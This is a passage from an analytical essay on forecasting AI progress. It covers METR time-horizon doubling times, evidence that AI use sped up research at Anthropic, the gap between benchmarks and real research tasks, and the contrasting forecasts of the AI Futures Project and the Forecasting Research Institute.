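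The same reasoning can give a good forecast of how many targets will be reached each year, even when the timing of any single one is extremely uncertain. Suppose there are 10,000 targets whose difficulties follow the log-uniform prior from earlier, spread over ten tenfold ranges of effort, and that effort grows tenfold every year. Each target is equally likely to be reached in any of the ten years. But if the difficulties are independent, about 1,000 targets will be reached every year, give or take 60. Progress is then steady for as long as effort keeps growing exponentially.

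### What breaks the averaging

Independence matters enormously here. If every pair of searches has a correlation *ρ* between their gains, the relative spread becomes

(*σ*/*μ*) × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*),

which never falls below (*σ*/*μ*)√*ρ*, however many searches there are. With 1,500 searches and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the yearly total rises from 1.2 points to 4.6. Real searches share chips, base models, evaluators and fashionable ideas, so a correlation of that size seems easy to reach. A shortage of chips or a flaw in a common evaluator would slow many searches together.

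Averaging also does less to smooth progress when the gains have heavy tails, as the waiting times did in some earlier examples. If the chance of a gain larger than *x* falls as *x*^(−1.5), running a hundred times as many searches makes the total only about 4.6 times as steady. If it falls as *x*^(−0.5), the total is on average only about twice the largest single gain, no matter how many searches contribute. Progress then depends on a few breakthroughs, and it may have been smooth only because no large one has happened recently.

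Steady overall progress also does little to help predict when a target that needs one particular discovery will be reached. In the example with 10,000 targets, the forecaster knows almost exactly how many will be reached next year, but any given target still has only a 10% chance of being reached that year. A forecast of an index is therefore most useful when many different combinations of advances could produce the result.

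### From a 12-hour task to a month of work

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 167 takes

log₂(167/12) = 3.80 doublings,

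or about 338 days at the faster rate and 745 days at the slower one. Counting from the model's release, that means January 2027 or February 2028.

The starting value is just as uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours.

| Starting horizon | Days to 167 hours, doubling every 89 days | Days to 167 hours, doubling every 196 days |
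|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 450 | 992 |
| 12 hours | 338 | 745 |
| 66 hours | 119 | 263 |

The corner values are less likely than the middle row because errors in different models' horizons tend to go in the same direction. An unusually easy set of tasks, for example, would raise every model's horizon but leave the doubling time about the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one model's horizon.

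Epoch's index allows a rough check. At 14 points a year and five points per doubling, horizons would double about every 130 days and reach the month-long task about 495 days from the same start. The five-point rule of thumb applies to the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80% as at 50%.

Both of METR's doubling times predate a March 2026 correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction probably has little effect on the trend. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. Lowering only the last value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

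The shortage of long tasks was a larger problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few harder tasks to set a reliable upper limit. By May, it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

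A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best models' time horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes between March 2023 and December 2024, mostly within this easier range. The 89-day rate is partly based on those models, so it may be too fast for tasks longer than 12 hours.

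### When AI speeds up the search

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that whatever produced it will continue. But AI systems now help develop their successors, so the chance of success can change during the forecast period. This also happens when an operator upgrades the model in the middle of a single search, except that in AI development the search itself produces the upgrades.

Suppose the hazard for some target starts at *h* per month and grows at a rate *g*. The chance of still waiting after *t* months is

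P(*T* > *t*) = exp(−*h*(*e*^(*gt*) − 1)/*g*).

The table uses a starting hazard of 1% per month.

| Hazard | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 5 months | 69 months | 300 months |
| Doubles once, at the start | 3 months | 35 months | 150 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 4 months | 28 months | 50 months |

Doubling the search speed once halves every percentile of the waiting time. Doubling it repeatedly barely changes the chance of an early success but removes most of the long waits, so the long-run forecast depends on whether the acceleration continues. Neither helps if the search has no chance of succeeding, as may be true of the palindrome problem.

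AI that speeds up AI research doesn't guarantee explosive progress, because whether acceleration continues also depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes six months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each new generation needs 1.3 times as much work as the last, development times shrink to 5.2, 4.5 and 3.9 months. Even an endless series of generations would take only 45 months in total, although real development would hit physical limits long before that many generations. If each new generation needs 1.7 times as much work, development times grow to 6.8, 7.7 and 8.7 months, even though AI contributes more each time.

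Any part of the work that AI does not speed up also limits the gain. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

If 55% of research time is sped up 12-fold (*f* = 55%, *k* = 12), research as a whole goes about twice as fast. Making that 55% instantaneous would raise the overall speed-up to only 2.2 times.

### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

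In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people supervised the work. The share also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

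METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate of the speed of AI progress at the company. It is based on an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data and uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which includes unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

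METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of about two, though the true value could be between 1.3 and 3. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

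The data could also show a single jump followed by a smaller increase in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone fit a jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including those models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew the graph without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. With so few models since October 2025, the choice between these readings depends largely on judgement. A forecaster who mistakes part of a jump for a change of slope will overestimate next year's progress.

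The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR thinks these can't explain why it lasted. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. The two views are partly compatible, since spending also pays for staff, data and experiments. Outsiders can't check either properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

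METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in that conclusion. This is the weakest part of the case for rapid feedback, because a shared bottleneck would stop many searches at once.

### Slower progress on real work

Benchmarks made of self-contained, checkable tasks may overstate how much AI can do for research. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The task lengths predicted from Epoch's index and METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

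Much of that gap may arise because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while a company's own researchers already know their code. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. Adjusting for an 18-fold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of about two.

Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has lengthened much more slowly than the forecasts. But the speed depends on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 update, reports that from March to October agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to the middle of each range gives these horizons:

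| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The fit is very rough because there are only two data points per month, especially at 80%, which is far outside the measured range. But it suggests that agents are succeeding at more of the hard tasks while remaining unreliable on easier ones. Unreliable agents may be good enough for a search with a dependable evaluator, which can discard their failures, but work without one needs reliable agents.

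Progress also differs by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An automated search can't start until someone has designed its evaluator, so weakness at designing evaluations could hold back many searches at once.

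### A simulation and a panel

The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both forecast AI as a whole, but they use very different methods. AI Futures uses an explicit model that, unlike the evolution anchor, starts from current systems. The model extends METR's time horizons to the point where AI can take over a company's coding, then simulates how automated coding and better research judgement speed up further progress. The project's April 2026 update assumed that horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

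This model represents search difficulty in two ways. One is the horizon needed to automate coding, and whether successive doublings get easier or harder. The other is how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, as in the example of successive generations. The model treats both as smooth quantities, so it can't easily represent a single missing discovery that holds up all progress.

The project has shortened its forecasts since METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. The project thinks a system able to automate all AI research will more likely than not appear that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

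The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has a mixed record. According to Naam, its fast version had AI completing coding tasks several months long by late 2026, while an estimate based on Anthropic's index puts the best available models at tasks of 30 to 40 hours. On the speed of research, thezvi considers METR's figure several months ahead of the scenario.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, and the median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, although combining medians is only approximate. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, and the institute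 thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Each panel member decides how much weight to give trends, bottlenecks and missing discoveries, with no separate input for search difficulty. The forecast can therefore include obstacles that nobody knows how to model, but disagreements are hard to trace because the median doesn't show how members weighted these factors. With AI Futures, a critic can change the doubling time or the diminishing returns and see how far the date moves.

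The two groups also forecast different targets. AI Futures asks about automating AI research, while the panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Requiring every occupation can add decades. Suppose there are 100 such occupations, and each independently takes five years on average to automate, with a constant chance of success. AI would automate half of them within about three and a half years, but the last would take about 26 years on average. General improvements in AI would probably make many occupations automatable at around the same time and shorten that delay. In this example, an index would rise quickly in the first few years, while most of the wait for the last occupation remained.
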